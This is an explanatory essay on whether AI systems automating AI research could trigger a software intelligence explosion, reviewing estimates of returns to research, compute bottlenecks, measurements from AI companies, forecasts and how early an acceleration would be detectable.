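The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Economists call it the returns to research and estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If the returns are above 1, each doubling of research raises efficiency by more than enough to double research again.

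Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares their estimated range with other published estimates and a new one.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
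| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI systems | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The value for chess is below 1, so progress in chess programs would probably have slowed down even if the programs could have done all the research themselves.

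Tadepalli's own figure is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold per year while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is very uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of annual efficiency gains from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in staff, the lowest estimate would give returns (r) of 0.47, which would mean a fizzle, and the highest would give 2.7, which would mean a rapid explosion. The published estimates of r therefore do little to show which outcome to expect.

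Tadepalli also objects to treating research as one quantity that more AI labour can always increase. If it were, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI must become more efficient, so that the same computers do more research, and also capable of a growing share of research tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, while if only the share of tasks grows, a fixed stock of computers has to divide its work among more tasks.

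Improvements in efficiency and capability have separate returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, and knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

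The estimate for capability depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He also assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. But METR's tasks are easier to score than much of AI research, so the share of research that AI can do may be growing more slowly than this estimate implies.

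### Whether computing power would hold research back

All these estimates leave open whether AI researchers would have enough computers for their experiments. This is the problem of the restaurant that hires ninety more cooks but buys no more stoves. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both starting at 1 and equally important. Total research effort is then

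F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is 2 and labour grows a thousandfold while K stays the same, research effort grows 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. In that case, an explosion driven by software alone is implausible, because it would require ideas to get easier to find so fast that even a fixed number of human researchers would produce one.

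In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with computing will buy much more of it per employee. Their first analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which means that a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when its price relative to wages halves.

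But experiments on leading models need more computing power as those models grow. In a second analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments. The same data support either conclusion, depending on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

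There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they assumed from it that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. That is just under the threshold below which a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion.

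AI systems doing research might loosen this limit by choosing experiments better. Whitfill and Wu note that a company able to predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. They treat this ability as fixed, though a good AI researcher might improve it.

The stock of computers can grow too. In a 2026 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, Tom Davidson and three other economists studied networks of feedback loops. In one such loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. Two loops can accelerate together when neither would alone. Suppose that doubling software quality multiplies the pace of software research by 2^0.5 and that of chip research by 2^0.6, while doubling chip quality multiplies the pace of chip research by 2^0.5 and that of software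 research by 2^0.6. Either field would slow down if the other stood still. If both double, each goes 2^1.1, or 2.14, times as fast, more than enough for growth to keep accelerating. Such loops make an explosion more likely in the long run, but they work more slowly than a loop that needs only software.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. They define the loop's strength as the product of three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first is the returns to research, which they take to be 1. The second is how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable. The third is how much capability, measured on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, grows as algorithms become more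 efficient. They put this third number at 6.5.

With these values, each additional point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues check this by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came with the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The loop would then have a bit less than 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

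Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the conclusion also depends on how fast efficiency grows, which the paper assumes is threefold a year. If it grew tenfold, the highest estimate they list, the returns to research would be 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 per cent per point, so 9 per cent would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to add more than the last, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

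The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall if AI improves only some parts of the training process and the others become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI helps most with tasks whose results a computer can check easily. The acceleration might then be mostly limited to programming, mathematics and similar fields.

### What AI companies have measured

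Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. The company weighted each of 378 kinds of task by the staff time it takes and had its own models rate how far Claude had automated it. Tadepalli could not use the results because Anthropic has published only the totals.

If the other 74 per cent of the work takes people as long as before and nothing can replace it, the work as a whole can go at most 1.35 times as fast, even if Claude's share takes no time. The growth of Claude's share is more informative. It was under 1 per cent in February, so the part led by people shrank by about a quarter in six months. With that figure in place of the estimate from time horizons, Tadepalli's formula gives returns to capability of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which is too low for an explosion. This check is rough because companies take time to hand over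 work that AI can already do, and because the share was growing faster by the end than at the start.

A different Anthropic test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, compared the decisions of human AI researchers with Claude's. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. Better decisions reduce the number of experiments needed, so this result is more relevant to a shortage of computing power than the amount of code Claude writes is.

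OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. By mid-August, according to Li and colleagues, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. These figures measure how much AI labour OpenAI uses, and a company could use a hundred times as much and make little more progress if the agents mostly repeat one another's work.

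OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) comes closer to measuring results. In October, staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of them, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent on tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent on writing the code that delivers models to users. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the rate may have risen partly because they learned what the agents do well. Success at individual tasks also doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

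The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first large training run. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

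Here the models themselves got better faster at about the time AI took over much more of the research, which is what a closed loop would produce. But OpenAI did not hold its staff, data or computing power constant, and one very good idea from a person could have had the same effect. A single increase in speed is also not a self-sustaining acceleration, which would require the speed to keep rising as models improve. Lower loss on one company's code does not necessarily mean better judgment about which research to pursue.

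In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. The forecasters who wrote the update all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the one with the earliest forecast gave this only an even chance of happening before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

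These forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so they are not independent evidence of that speed-up. But they show how quickly informed opinion has changed. In a study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts gains from both chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

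None of these measurements shows a closed loop as Cunningham and colleagues define it. To demonstrate one, a company would have to show that better AI produced better research, that this research produced still better AI, and that progress kept accelerating without more staff or computers. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomised trials of how much more productive researchers become with more capable AI, which could directly measure the least understood part of the loop.

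### How early an acceleration would be visible

Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The average wait between improvements stays constant under steady growth and shrinks in an explosion, although chance can make any single wait long or short. The table, which uses growth estimates from Chan and colleagues, shows how many improvements an observer must see before the risk of a wrong verdict falls to 5 per cent.

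| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until the verdict | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small improvements, observers will learn whether AI research is speeding itself up while most of the time to act remains, but if it comes in a few large jumps, they will learn this when almost no time is left. Average growth can be the same at first in both cases, so the growth rate alone doesn't show how much warning to expect.

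Real observers would need longer than the observer in this model, who sees every improvement as it happens and knows both the original pace and exactly how fast the suspected acceleration would be. Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that an observer who didn't know the original pace would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements. People outside the companies see only occasional new models and published statistics. Even if they correctly concluded that progress was accelerating, the cause might be additional chips rather than AI research by AI.

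The wait for an explosion could also be long. Li and colleagues worked out an example from a published range for the returns to research, 0.73 to 2.09. In that example, the returns have a 74 per cent chance of being high enough for an explosion. If they are, the typical wait is about 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. If the returns were only slightly above 1, the explosion would look like ordinary exponential growth for years.

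Ord thinks that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions, because growth could later speed up or slow down enough to change the outcome. For example, growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third is faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for later training on tasks that a computer can check. If those times stopped getting shorter, a singularity would become much less likely, although research could still be many times faster than people had ever managed.
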